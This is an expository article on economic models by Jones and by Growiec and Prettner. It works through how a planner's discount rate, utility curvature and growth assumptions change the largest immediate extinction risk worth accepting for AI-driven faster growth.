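# Time preference and the acceptance of immediate existential risk in economic models

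## The choice between safe slow growth and risky fast growth

Several economists have modelled the development of advanced artificial intelligence as a gamble that either makes incomes grow several times faster than they do now or causes human extinction. They calculate the largest chance of extinction that a decision-maker should accept in exchange for faster growth. This limit depends partly on how much weight the decision-maker gives to the distant future.

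In economic models, greater patience can make people either more or less willing to risk immediate extinction for faster growth. Patient people have more reason to refuse the gamble because they care more about the future that extinction would destroy. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2023) links this reasoning to the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Growiec and Prettner (2026), who extend Jones's work in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that a more patient population would accept a higher risk, because patience also raises the value of the abundance that humanity enjoys if it survives. Their own calculations support this claim under some assumptions about wellbeing and contradict it under others, and Jones finds both effects in a single model.

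### The risk cutoff

In welfare economics, a social planner is an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone by adding up wellbeing over time. If the planner refuses the technology, the economy keeps growing at its ordinary rate g0, which Jones puts at 2% a year, and no new danger arises. V0 is the total discounted wellbeing of that future.

If the planner accepts, humanity faces a one-time extinction risk of δ at the moment of the choice. With probability 1 − δ, people survive and the economy grows at a faster rate, g1. Jones sets g1 at 10% a year, and Growiec and Prettner test values from 5% to 40%. V1 is the value of this faster-growing future. The planner assigns extinction a value of zero.

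Accepting is therefore worth (1 − δ)V1 on average, and the planner should accept as long as this is at least V0. Solving for δ gives the risk cutoff, the largest one-off risk at which the gamble is still no worse than refusing:

δ* = 1 − V0/V1

Suppose V0 is 100 and V1 is 125. The cutoff is then 1 − 100/125, or 20%. At a risk of 20%, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 125 = 100, the same as staying put. At 10% it is worth 112.5, so the planner takes it, while at 30% it is worth 87.5.

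The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two values. A planner who becomes more patient will value both futures more highly. If both values rise tenfold, V0 to 1,000 and V1 to 1,250, the cutoff stays at 20%. If V0 rises to 1,000 but V1 rises to 1,500, the cutoff climbs to 33%, and if V1 reaches only 1,100, it drops to 9%. A more patient planner has both more to lose and more to gain, so patience raises the cutoff if V1 grows by a larger proportion than V0 and lowers it if V1 grows by a smaller one.

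The model is deliberately simple. The planner makes one permanent choice and cannot wait for a safer version of the technology or spend money on making it safer. Jones acknowledges both omissions.

### How discounting weighs the future

To get V0 or V1, the planner multiplies wellbeing t years from now by e^(−ρt) and adds up the results over all future years. The number ρ is the effective discount rate, and patience, in these models, just means that ρ is low. Rates that look alike on paper treat distant centuries very differently:

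| Effective discount rate (ρ) | Weight of wellbeing in 50 years | Weight of wellbeing in 200 years | Value of an endless future at today's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 82% | 1,000 years of present wellbeing |
| 1% | 61% | 14% | 100 years of present wellbeing |
| 3% | 22% | 0.2% | 33 years of present wellbeing |

The last column is 1/ρ. Lowering ρ from 3% to 1% triples the value of a future that stays like today, but it multiplies the weight of year 200 by about 55. A lower ρ therefore raises the relative value of whichever option has later benefits.

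Some of ρ may be pure time preference, which means giving wellbeing less weight only because it comes later. The rest can reflect a hazard rate, a chance per year of dying that stays constant for as long as the danger lasts. At a hazard rate of 1%, a person has a 61% chance of being alive in 50 years and a 14% chance of being alive in 200, if nothing else kills them. These are the weights in the middle row of the table. Someone with no pure time preference who allows for this risk discounts future wellbeing exactly as if they had a pure time preference of 1% a year.

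Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, examine which risks different people should include in their discount rates. A selfish individual adds the personal risk of death to the risk of human extinction, since either one would end the individual's consumption. For someone who cares about a whole family line, births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction, so the discount rate is the death rate plus the extinction rate minus the birth rate. Suppose people die at 1% a year, births just make up for the deaths, and humanity runs a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction. The selfish individual then discounts at 1.1% and the person who cares about the family line at 0.1%, a gap slightly wider than the one between the first two rows of the table.

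Population growth works like negative discounting for the same reason. If the population grows by 1% a year and the planner adds up everyone's wellbeing, each later year adds more to the total, which offsets one percentage point of discounting. In Jones's model, the effective discount rate is pure time preference plus the death rate minus the birth rate, which comes to 2% at his baseline values. This offset disappears if the planner cares about average wellbeing in each year instead of the total, and Growiec and Prettner also allow for positions in between.

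The models have to keep the one-off risk δ separate from ρ because a danger that people face once affects future years differently from one that persists. A one-off risk of 20% reduces the expected value of every later year by 20%. An annual hazard rate of 1% reduces the weight of next year by only about 1%, but it reduces the weight of a year two centuries away by 86%.

Jones assumes that the certain death of 10% of the population is as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He grants that many people feel the risk of extinction is worse, and that including this feeling in the model could lower the cutoffs.

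### From consumption to wellbeing

Faster growth means more consumption, and the planner needs to know how much wellbeing the extra consumption buys. Economists call this wellbeing utility. The models use a standard formula in which c is consumption per person, the curvature γ sets how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer, and ū is a constant:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1

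When γ = 0, utility is linear, so an extra dollar adds as much to a rich person's wellbeing as to a poor person's. When γ = 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. When γ is above 1, utility is bounded, because the gains from each further doubling shrink so quickly that wellbeing never exceeds the ceiling ū.

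The constant ū matters here because one of the possible outcomes is extinction, so the planner has to compare being alive with being dead. In most economic problems it has no effect, since adding the same amount of wellbeing to every year doesn't change the choice between two ways of spreading consumption over a life of fixed length. Jones sets the value of death at zero and points out that any other number would do, because only the gap between life and death counts. Life then has to be worth more than zero, and without ū it would not be. At γ = 2, the formula without the constant gives −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption, so a planner using it would prefer extinction.

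Jones sets ū based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. The value of a year of life is v = u(c)/(u′(c)c), where u(c) is the utility of living through a year. Dividing by u′(c), the utility of one extra dollar of consumption, converts this into dollars, and dividing by c expresses it in years of consumption. A typical US estimate values the life of a 40-year-old with another 40 years to live at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000, so Jones sets v = 6, which means a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

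The figure is uncertain. Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), keeps the $10 million but uses annual consumption of $56,000, which makes the remaining life worth about 180 years of consumption. Over the same 40 years, that is only about 4.5 years of consumption per year of life. The $10 million value also comes from people's choices about small personal risks, and it may not apply to a large risk that everyone bears together. Growiec and Prettner instead fix the level of utility by setting it to zero at a subsistence minimum of consumption, and the choice between the two methods makes a large difference to the acceptable risk.

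With today's consumption as the unit and v = 6, a year of life today is worth 6 units of utility whatever the curvature. What happens above today's level is another matter:

| Consumption per person | Linear (γ = 0) | Logarithmic (γ = 1) | Bounded (γ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Twice today's | 7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Ten times today's | 15 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 times today's | 1,005 | 12.9 | 6.999 |
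| Without limit | no ceiling | no ceiling | 7 |

Suppose the alternative to the gamble were permanent stagnation at today's level, and success made everyone ten times richer immediately and permanently. The cutoff would be 1 − 6/8.3, or 28%, with logarithmic utility and 13% with γ = 2. If success brought unlimited consumption, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction, while one with γ = 2 would still stop at 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Using the later estimate of 4.5 for v raises the 14% to 18%, so the value of a year of life matters, but much less than whether utility has a ceiling.

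With bounded utility, the formula makes life worse than death below a certain level of consumption. Jones (2013) sets this problem aside in *Life and Growth* because that level is very low for plausible parameters. With v = 6 and American consumption of $40,000, the level is about $5,700 a year at γ = 2 and about $11,000 at γ = 3. Many people live on less than that and plainly do not regard their lives as worse than death. This does not directly affect the calculation for a planner who starts at American living standards and expects them to rise, but it is a reason not to read the function as a description of how people in general value their lives.

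### Origins of the models

The method comes from the economics of valuing lives. Jones credits earlier work by Sherwin Rosen, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel, and William Nordhaus, as well as a paper on health spending that he wrote with Robert Hall. Hall and Jones argued that as people get richer, additional daily consumption adds less and less to their well-being, so extra days of life become worth more to them than extra consumption. Spending on health therefore takes a rising share of income.

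*Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) applies the same reasoning to technologies that can kill. The paper grew out of a simple model, set out in the 2013 version, that Jones compares to Russian roulette. A person who lives for one period can do research or stop. Research raises consumption by a fraction g with probability 1 − δ and kills the researcher with probability δ. This is the choice between V0 and (1 − δ)V1, with a single period in place of a long future. Research is worth doing when g is greater than about v × δ/(1 − δ). With v = 6, research that carries a 1% risk of death is worth doing only if it would raise consumption by more than about 6%.

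At γ = 2, v rises from 6 to 13 when people's consumption doubles, and the same 1% risk then requires a gain of about 13%. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v rises only to 6.7, but it keeps rising as consumption grows, so for any γ of 1 or more a society eventually becomes rich enough to stop the risky research. Below γ = 1, research can continue forever. An early draft of *Life and Growth* (Jones 2010) suggests that the danger could strike people independently, as asbestos and lead paint did, or everyone at once, as a nuclear holocaust would.

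*The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), the final form of the paper on AI, takes up the second reading. It contains two models. In the first, society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction, but for simplicity the whole gain and the whole danger arrive immediately. Society should keep running the AI until v reaches 10, the ratio of growth to danger. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years' worth of growth, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones calls this result surprising in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*. With γ = 2, society stops after four and a half years' worth, at a risk of 4%. If the yearly danger is 2% instead of 1%, it should never start. None of these figures depends on ρ, because consumption stays constant after the gamble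 and a lower discount rate therefore raises the value of every possible future by the same factor.

In the second model the risk is still immediate, but consumption then grows each year at either g0 or g1. Both paths start from the same living standard and diverge over time. The present value of the faster path's advantage depends on how much weight the planner gives to later years, so the cutoff δ* depends on ρ.

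## Why patience can raise the acceptable risk

Whether patience raises the cutoff depends on which value gains proportionally more from a lower discount rate, V0 or V1. How much each gains depends on when its wellbeing arrives.

### The duration rule

Take either future and write u(t) for wellbeing t years from now. Its value is the discounted total over all future years:

V = ∫ e^(−ρt) u(t) dt

Suppose ρ rises by a tenth of a percentage point. Wellbeing ten years away loses about 1% of its weight and wellbeing a century away loses almost 10%, because the loss is roughly proportional to the distance in time. The loss to V as a whole is therefore proportional to the average date at which its wellbeing arrives, if each date counts according to its share of V. This average is the duration of the stream:

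D = (1/V) ∫ t e^(−ρt) u(t) dt

Investors use the same measure for bonds. A bond with a duration of ten years loses about 1% of its price when interest rates rise by 0.1 percentage points. In symbols, dV/dρ = −D × V.

The cutoff follows from the ratio V0/V1, which equals 1 − δ*. When ρ rises a little, V0 shrinks at the proportional rate D0 and V1 at the proportional rate D1, so the ratio changes at the rate D1 − D0. Rearranging gives

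dδ*/dρ = (1 − δ*)(D0 − D1)

If the future the planner might gain comes later on average than the future put at risk, D1 is larger than D0 and the right-hand side is negative. A lower ρ then raises the cutoff, so a more patient planner accepts more risk. If D1 is smaller than D0, a more patient planner accepts less risk, and if the two are equal, patience makes no difference.

For example, suppose the cutoff is 20% and the duration is 50 years for the stake and 60 years for the prize. Lowering ρ by 0.1 percentage points then raises the cutoff by about (1 − 0.2) × (60 − 50) × 0.001, or 0.8 percentage points.

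The rule holds for any utility function and any growth path, provided that both values are finite, the risk is immediate and the same ρ applies to both futures. It depends on the timing of benefits, not their size, so a very large gain can justify a large risk even when patience has no effect on the cutoff. The durations also change with ρ, so the rule gives the direction of the effect only at a particular starting value of ρ, and further patience can reverse that direction.

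### When every gain arrives at once

In Jones's simpler model, where the whole gain and the whole danger arrive immediately, every future has the same duration. Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves a chance of survival of e^(−δT), where δ is, in this model only, the risk that each year of use adds. For a population of N, the expected value is

e^(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ

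Since 1/ρ multiplies the value of every possible T, the best T does not depend on ρ. A stream of constant wellbeing has a duration of 1/ρ whatever the level of wellbeing, so at ρ = 2% a rich future and a poor one both have a duration of 50 years.

The stopping rule balances the gain from one more year of use, a fraction g of consumption, against the expected loss of life, which is worth δ × v(c). The two are equal when

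v(c) = g/δ

Jones's full results for growth of 10% a year also cover γ = 3:

| Risk per year of use | Curvature (γ) | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | today's | 0% |

The bottom row is zero throughout because 10% growth justifies a 2% yearly risk only if a year of life is worth no more than five years of consumption, and it is already worth six. At that value, growth justifies a yearly risk of up to 10%/6, or about 1.7%. Jones says his 1% and 2% risks are made up, so the table is better evidence about the model's sensitivity to its assumptions than about AI.

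The result also depends on income. With logarithmic utility, v is below 5 for anyone who consumes less than about 37% of the American average, or roughly $15,000 a year. Such a person would want to start using the AI even at a 2% yearly risk. Jones expects poorer people in general to be more willing to accept the risk, since extra consumption is worth more to them.

Tom Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, gives the example of an AI that brings 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk. Society would then run it until a year of life was worth 30 years of consumption. Starting from v = 6, reaching that point takes 80 years of growth with logarithmic utility, at a total risk of 55%. With γ = 2, it takes about five years, at a total risk of 5%. Tripling the growth rate changes the result greatly with logarithmic utility but barely changes it with γ = 2, and ρ still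 affects neither result.

This neutrality depends on the assumption that the economy doesn't grow without the AI. Houlden instead lets the economy grow at 2% a year once the AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years of use. In one of his cases, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15, and in another, the planner no longer uses the AI at all.

With logarithmic utility, the discount rate ρ again affects the decision, and society should now stop when v(c) = (g1 − g0)/δ − g0/ρ. With g1 = 10%, g0 = 2% and a yearly risk δ of 1%, the AI runs for 16 years if ρ is 5%, for 10 years if ρ is 2%, and not at all if ρ is 1%. Patience makes this planner more cautious because each further year of use lifts consumption straight away, while the future at stake keeps getting richer for centuries. A lower discount rate therefore raises the value of that future proportionally more than the value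 of the extra consumption.

### Steady growth with logarithmic utility

The result turns around if accepting the gamble means faster growth for good. Take today's consumption as the unit and let it grow at a constant rate g, so that after t years it is e^(gt). Logarithmic utility then rises in a straight line, u(t) = v + gt, and the discounted total is

V = v/ρ + g/ρ²

The term v/ρ is the value of keeping today's level of wellbeing forever. The term g/ρ² is the value of everything that growth adds to it. Both futures contain the same v/ρ, so the gap between them is (g1 − g0)/ρ². Dividing this gap by V1 gives the cutoff:

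δ* = (g1 − g0)/(ρv + g1)

Since ρ appears only in the denominator, and with a plus sign, a lower ρ always raises the cutoff. With v = 6, g0 = 2% and g1 = 10%:

| Effective discount rate (ρ) | Value of today's level, forever | Added by 2% growth | Added by 10% growth | Risk cutoff (δ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 8 | 40 | 20% |
| 2% | 300 | 50 | 250 | 36% |
| 1% | 600 | 200 | 1,000 | 50% |
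| 0.2% | 3,000 | 5,000 | 25,000 | 71% |

Halving the discount rate from 2% to 1% doubles the value of today's level of wellbeing, from 300 to 600, but quadruples the value of the gains from growth. This is because the gains accumulate, so a year a century from now includes a hundred years of improvement, while today's level adds the same amount in every year. For an impatient planner, extinction mostly means losing life at roughly its present standard, which both futures offer. A patient planner gives more weight to the accumulated gains, which are five times as large in the risky future.

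The durations confirm this. Today's level has a duration of 1/ρ and the gains from growth have a duration of 2/ρ, so a future's value arrives later on average when growth makes up a larger share of it. At ρ = 2%, the durations are 57 years for ordinary growth and 73 years for fast growth. By the rule, lowering ρ by a tenth of a percentage point should raise the cutoff from 36% to about 37%, and the formula gives the same result.

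Jones's fuller model, in which consumption grows year by year, gives almost the same cutoff, 35%, when γ = 1.01 (close to the logarithmic case) and the effective discount rate is 2%.

As ρ approaches zero, the cutoff approaches 1 − g0/g1, or 80% here, and no longer depends on the value of a year of life. In the limit, the planner accepts the gamble whenever the expected growth rate, (1 − δ) × g1, exceeds the sure growth rate, g0, which is 2% here. This is a strange way to think about extinction, since merely being alive has no weight relative to the growth rate. It follows directly from a utility function in which wellbeing rises linearly over time without limit and eventually far exceeds any fixed amount.

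Still, under logarithmic utility, the cutoff stays below 80% no matter how patient the planner becomes, unless the gap in growth rates widens.

### How long the faster growth has to last

These cutoffs depend heavily on the distant future. At ρ = 1%, nearly three-quarters of the value of the growth gains comes from years more than a century away. By then, growth of 10% a year would have made people about 22,000 times richer than today, and each further doubling is still worth as much in the formula as the first. Growth may not continue for that long, and people may not benefit from it as the formula assumes.

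The doubt about growth is easy to build into the calculation. Suppose that success brings 10% growth for 50 years, after which the economy goes back to growing at 2%, permanently about 55 times richer than it would have been without the technology. Or suppose that success makes everyone ten times richer overnight and leaves the growth rate at 2%. Utility is logarithmic with v = 6 throughout, and the alternative is always steady growth of 2%:

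| Effective discount rate (ρ) | Cutoff if 10% growth lasts forever | Cutoff if 10% growth lasts 50 years | Cutoff for an immediate tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 19% | 26% |
| 2% | 36% | 27% | 25% |
| 1% | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| 0.2% | 71% | 19% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 13% | 8% |

With the overnight jump, greater patience always lowers the cutoff, because the gain is the same every year while what is at stake grows over time. Houlden describes the same mechanism for a jump to infinite consumption. A lower discount rate greatly increases the value of a slowly growing economy by giving more weight to wealthier future generations, but it adds less to the value of a future in which every generation already has maximum welfare.

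With a 50-year boom, the acceptable risk first rises and then falls as the planner becomes more patient. At ρ = 5%, wellbeing in year 50 carries only 8% of the weight of wellbeing today, so the end of the boom hardly matters to the planner, and the cutoff is close to the one for permanent fast growth. A planner with a rate of 2% accepts more risk because the later decades of the boom, when most of its benefits arrive, carry more weight. Below about 1%, further patience makes the planner more cautious because it shifts weight to the long future after the boom, when the lead gained from the boom stays fixed but the wellbeing at stake keeps rising.

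Even for someone who accepts logarithmic utility, the logarithmic formula justifies a patient planner's gamble only if the advantage of the risky path keeps widening over the whole period the planner cares about. For a planner with ρ = 0.2%, that period is many centuries, so believing that AI would accelerate growth for a few decades is not enough.

### Estimates for growth of 5% to 40%

Growiec and Prettner assume that the faster growth is permanent. They set growth without the technology at 1.75% a year, based on historical data. They reason that human thinking currently limits how fast an economy can grow, and that an AI able to do every job would remove this limit. Output could then grow as fast as the stock of computers and robots, and computing hardware has historically improved by 20% to 30% a year. They combine a wider range of growth rates with discount rates from 0.2% to 5%.

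The largest immediate extinction risks that their planner tolerates under logarithmic utility are:

| Growth with AI | ρ = 5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 9% | 21% | 45% |
| 10% | 13% | 20% | 40% | 68% |
| 20% | 25% | 35% | 59% | 82% |
| 30% | 34% | 45% | 69% | 88% |
| 40% | 41% | 53% | 75% | 91% |

Patience raises the tolerated risk in every row, and it can matter more than the growth rate. A planner with ρ = 0.2% accepts a higher risk for 5% growth than a planner with ρ = 5% accepts for 40% growth.

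Growiec and Prettner attribute this pattern to timing. If extinction happens, it happens immediately; otherwise, high growth follows. More patient planners place a higher value on the resulting abundance, so patience raises the risk they accept. Growiec and Prettner contrast this with a danger that is certain to strike at a later date, where patience makes the planner more demanding.

This explanation of the paper's results under logarithmic utility is right but incomplete, since patience also raises the value of the future without AI. Patience raises the acceptable risk only because it increases the value of the fast-growing future by a larger proportion. If consumption instead jumped overnight, extinction would be just as immediate and survivors would be much richer, but patience would lower the acceptable risk.

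All the figures in the table fit the formula δ* = (g1 − g0)/(ρv + g1), with v at about 10.8 instead of 6. The value is higher because Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at subsistence, which makes a year of life worth the logarithm of the ratio of actual to subsistence consumption. A v of 10.8 implies that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive. That is roughly the ratio for an American if subsistence costs a dollar a year.

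That seems far too little to live on. If subsistence cost a dollar a day, American consumption of $40,000 would be about 110 times subsistence and v would be 4.7. For growth of 30%, this change would raise the tolerated risk from 45% to 64% at ρ = 3%, but only from 88% to 91% at ρ = 0.2%, because the value of a year of life matters less as the discount rate falls. A more realistic subsistence level would therefore make the logarithmic planner even more tolerant of risk, and patience would still raise the acceptable risk.

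### When curvature is below 1

With γ below 1, extra consumption loses value more slowly than under logarithmic utility, and growth can outrun discounting altogether. The part of utility that depends on consumption is proportional to c^(1−γ). If consumption grows at the rate g1, this part grows at the rate (1 − γ)g1, while discounting shrinks its weight at the rate ρ. The total is finite only if discounting is faster:

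ρ > (1 − γ)g1

At γ = 0.7 and 10% growth, utility eventually grows at 0.3 × 10%, or 3% a year. If ρ is 3% or less, each later year adds at least as much to the total as the year before it, so V1 is infinite. As long as V0 is finite, V0/V1 is then zero and the cutoff is 100%, which means the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

The cutoff rises steeply as ρ falls towards 3%. With v = 6 and ordinary growth of 2%, it is 41% at ρ = 5%, 59% at 4%, 74% at 3.5% and 94% at 3.1%. In terms of the duration rule, the average date of the prize moves later without limit as ρ approaches 3%, while the duration of the stake stays finite.

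Growiec and Prettner's results for γ = 0.7 show the same threshold. With 5% growth, their planner accepts a risk of up to 22% at ρ = 5% and up to 40% at ρ = 3%. At ρ = 1%, which is below the threshold of 1.5%, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty. With 10% growth, the planner accepts up to 56% at ρ = 5% and any risk short of certainty at ρ = 3%. With growth of 20% or more, any risk short of certainty is acceptable even at ρ = 5%. At their lowest rate, 0.2%, the future without AI is also infinitely valuable, so the ratio that defines the cutoff is undefined.

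When growth is fast, a small departure from logarithmic utility is enough to cause this. At γ = 0.9 and 30% growth, the threshold for ρ is 3%. A planner with ρ = 3% would then accept any risk, whereas the planner with γ = 1 in Growiec and Prettner's table accepts at most 45%. Nobody can measure curvature precisely enough to tell 0.9 from 1, so an argument for gambling that relies on this case is very fragile.

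It also depends on growth never slowing down. If the 10% growth lasts only 50 years and then falls back to 2%, the cutoff for the planner with γ = 0.7, v = 6 and ρ = 3% drops from 100% to 42%. The 58-point difference comes entirely from faster growth more than 50 years after the choice.

Jones reaches the same extreme by assuming a singularity, in which AI immediately makes consumption infinite. The cutoff is then 100% for any γ of 1 or less, whatever the discount rate. He calls this result "unappealing" and notes that much of the economic literature uses values of γ above 1.

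Growiec and Prettner also prefer values above 1, because most estimates of individual risk aversion lie there. At their baseline of 1.5, the tolerated risk is below 1% at every growth rate and discount rate they test. A handful of political leaders or heads of AI companies might decide for everyone whether to deploy the technology, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually willing to run existential risks. They keep the lower curvature values as a rough way to model such a decision.

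## Why patience lowers the acceptable risk when utility is bounded

With γ above 1, wellbeing per year has a ceiling, which limits how much fast growth can be worth. Patience makes a planner more cautious because ordinary growth approaches the same ceiling, only more slowly. A patient planner cares about the long run, when wellbeing is almost the same under fast or ordinary growth.

### Fast growth brings the ceiling forward

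With γ = 2 and v = 6, a year's wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The gap between wellbeing and 7 is 1/c, which shrinks at the same rate as consumption grows. Growth of 10% a year raises wellbeing to 6.86 in 20 years, while growth of 2% takes 100 years to reach the same level.

The fast path's lead is therefore temporary. It starts at zero, peaks at 0.53 units after about 20 years, and falls to 0.36 after 50 years, 0.14 after 100 and 0.02 after 200. With logarithmic utility, the lead keeps widening, from 1.6 units after 20 years to 8 after 100 and 16 after 200.

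Summed over all future years without discounting, the lead from faster growth is 1/0.02 − 1/0.10 = 40 units. A year at the ceiling is worth 7 units, so the total benefit of faster growth is worth about 5.7 extra years of human existence at the ceiling.

The value that extinction would destroy grows without limit as ρ falls. When ρ falls from 1% to 0.1%, the value of the future without the technology rises about tenfold, from 667 to 6,952, while the gain from speed rises only from 24 to 38. A very patient planner's cutoff is roughly 5.7 × ρ, because the planner is willing to give up the equivalent of 5.7 years from a future that counts as 1/ρ years. At ρ = 0.1%, the cutoff is a little over 0.5%.

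### The hump

The exact cutoff follows from the discounted totals. With consumption growing at g, the value of a future is

V = 7/ρ − 1/(ρ + g)

The first term is the value of living at the ceiling forever, and the second is the wellbeing that people miss out on before they get there. Putting both growth rates into δ* = 1 − V0/V1 gives

δ* = (g1 − g0)ρ / [(ρ + g0)(6ρ + 7g1)]

Here ρ appears in the numerator as well as the denominator, so a lower ρ can move the cutoff either way. With g0 = 2% and g1 = 10%:

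| Effective discount rate (ρ) | Gain from faster growth (V1 − V0) | Duration without the technology | Duration with fast growth | Risk cutoff (δ*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 10.2 years | 10.4 years | 5.1% |
| 5% | 7.6 | 20.6 years | 20.7 years | 5.7% |
| 2% | 16.7 | 51.9 years | 51.0 years | 4.9% |
| 1% | 24.2 | 103.3 years | 101.2 years | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 37.7 | 1,006.5 years | 1,001.4 years | 0.5% |

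The cutoff rises slightly as ρ falls from 10%, peaks at 5.7% when ρ is about 4.8%, and then declines towards zero. A planner who discounts at 10% cares mostly about the first decade, when fast growth has only begun to raise utility. A somewhat more patient planner gives more weight to the second and third decades, when the utility gain from fast growth is largest, and so accepts more risk. Further patience mainly adds weight to later centuries, when that gain has disappeared but extinction would still destroy civilisation, so the cutoff falls.

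The order of the two durations reverses at the same point, as the duration rule requires. The fast-growing future has the later average date at ρ = 10%, but at ρ = 1% the future without the technology has the later date by 2.1 years, because its wellbeing takes longer to approach the ceiling. Raising ρ by 0.1 percentage points from 1% should therefore raise the cutoff by about 0.965 × 2.1 × 0.001, or 0.2 percentage points, which matches the actual increase.

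The hump exists for every γ above 1, but its place varies a lot:

| Effective discount rate (ρ) | γ = 1.01 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 20% | 9.5% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 35% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 47% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| 0.2% | 62% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Rate at which the cutoff peaks | 0.19% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |

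In general, the acceptable risk peaks at a discount rate of ρ = √[(γ − 1)(γ − 1 + 1/v) × g0 × g1]. With γ = 3, almost any discount rate that an economist would defend is below the peak, so greater patience lowers the acceptable risk. With γ = 1.5, the peak is in the middle of the usual range, and small changes in the discount rate around 2% or 3% hardly affect the acceptable risk.

The column for γ = 1.01 shows why γ = 1 should not be treated as a sharp threshold. Utility is bounded there too, but the ceiling is almost 18 times today's wellbeing, and with 2% growth it takes about 3,500 years to close half the gap between the two. The ceiling has almost no effect on a planner who discounts at 1%, who behaves as if utility were logarithmic. It matters only to planners with a discount rate below about 0.2%, because they give enough weight to the distant future.

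The result also depends on ordinary growth continuing. If living standards stayed at today's level forever without the technology, the slow path would never get closer to the ceiling and the fast path's lead would be permanent. With γ = 2, patience would then raise the cutoff, from 12% at ρ = 2% to 13% at 1% and towards a limit of 14%. This is an extreme assumption, but Growiec and Prettner think that growth without AI could fall below their 1.75%, because populations are ageing and research is yielding diminishing returns. With ordinary growth of 0.5%, the cutoff would be 9.3% at ρ = 2%, 8.3% at 1% and 2.2% at 0.1%. Slower ordinary growth makes the gamble more attractive and weakens the effect of patience, but as long as there is some growth, a patient enough planner still refuses almost any risk.

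### An instant singularity

An AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would be the best possible case for gambling on growth alone. Jones works out the cutoffs for this singularity as well as for 10% growth, at first with an effective discount rate of 2% and then with one of 0.55%:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, ρ = 2% | Singularity, ρ = 2% | Singularity, ρ = 0.55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 91% |
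| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 0.9% |

With γ = 2, going from 10% growth to a singularity with infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. Growth of 10% a year already brings people most of the way to the upper bound on utility within a few decades, so a singularity only gets them there sooner.

Jones's formula for the singularity cutoff, in the notation used here, is

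δ* = 1/[1 + (γ − 1)v] × 1/[1 + (γ − 1)g0/ρ]

The first factor is the share of maximum wellbeing that people do not yet have. With γ = 2 and v = 6 it is 1/7, or 14%, the risk the planner would accept if the alternative were permanent stagnation. The second factor accounts for ordinary growth, which would eventually deliver the missing seventh anyway. At ρ = 2% and g0 = 2% it is 1/2, which gives the 7.1% cutoff in the table. At ρ = 0.1% it is 1/21, and the cutoff drops to 0.7%.

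Since the first factor does not contain ρ and the second always falls as ρ falls, the cutoff falls steadily with ρ and has no hump. The gains from a singularity begin at once, so even a very impatient planner receives them in full, and more patience only gives more weight to what ordinary growth would have achieved. The cutoff goes to zero as ρ does. If the future is endless and effectively undiscounted, no immediate risk is worth taking, even for infinite consumption.

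The limit is also zero for 10% growth. Jones remarks in a footnote that discounting may not always have an effect in the same direction when growth rates are finite, and the hump is an example of this.

Short of the limit, even a very patient planner may still gamble with human survival. At γ = 2, a planner with ρ = 0.55%, which is already very patient by the standards of public policy, would accept a 3% chance of extinction for a singularity, though this is far below 93%.

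### Growiec and Prettner's statement about patience

Growiec and Prettner state without qualification that a more patient population would tolerate a higher risk of immediate extinction. For γ of 1 or less, their results bear this out wherever the cutoff is defined and below 100%. For γ above 1, their results mostly contradict it:

| Curvature and growth with AI | ρ = 5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.2% |
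|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.5, 10% growth | 0.16% | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.07% |
| γ = 1.5, 30% growth | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 0.08% |
| γ = 2, 10% growth | 0.0009% | 0.0009% | 0.0006% | 0.0002% |
| γ = 2, 30% growth | 0.0013% | 0.0012% | 0.0007% | 0.0002% |

The ten test cases combine five growth rates with these two curvatures. In all ten, a planner with ρ = 0.2% tolerates less risk than one with ρ = 3%. Lowering ρ from 5% to 3% raises the tolerated risk in only five cases, four of them with γ = 1.5. Lowering it from 3% to 1% raises the tolerated risk only with γ = 1.5 and 5% growth. These increases occur on the far side of the hump, where the tolerated risk falls as ρ rises.

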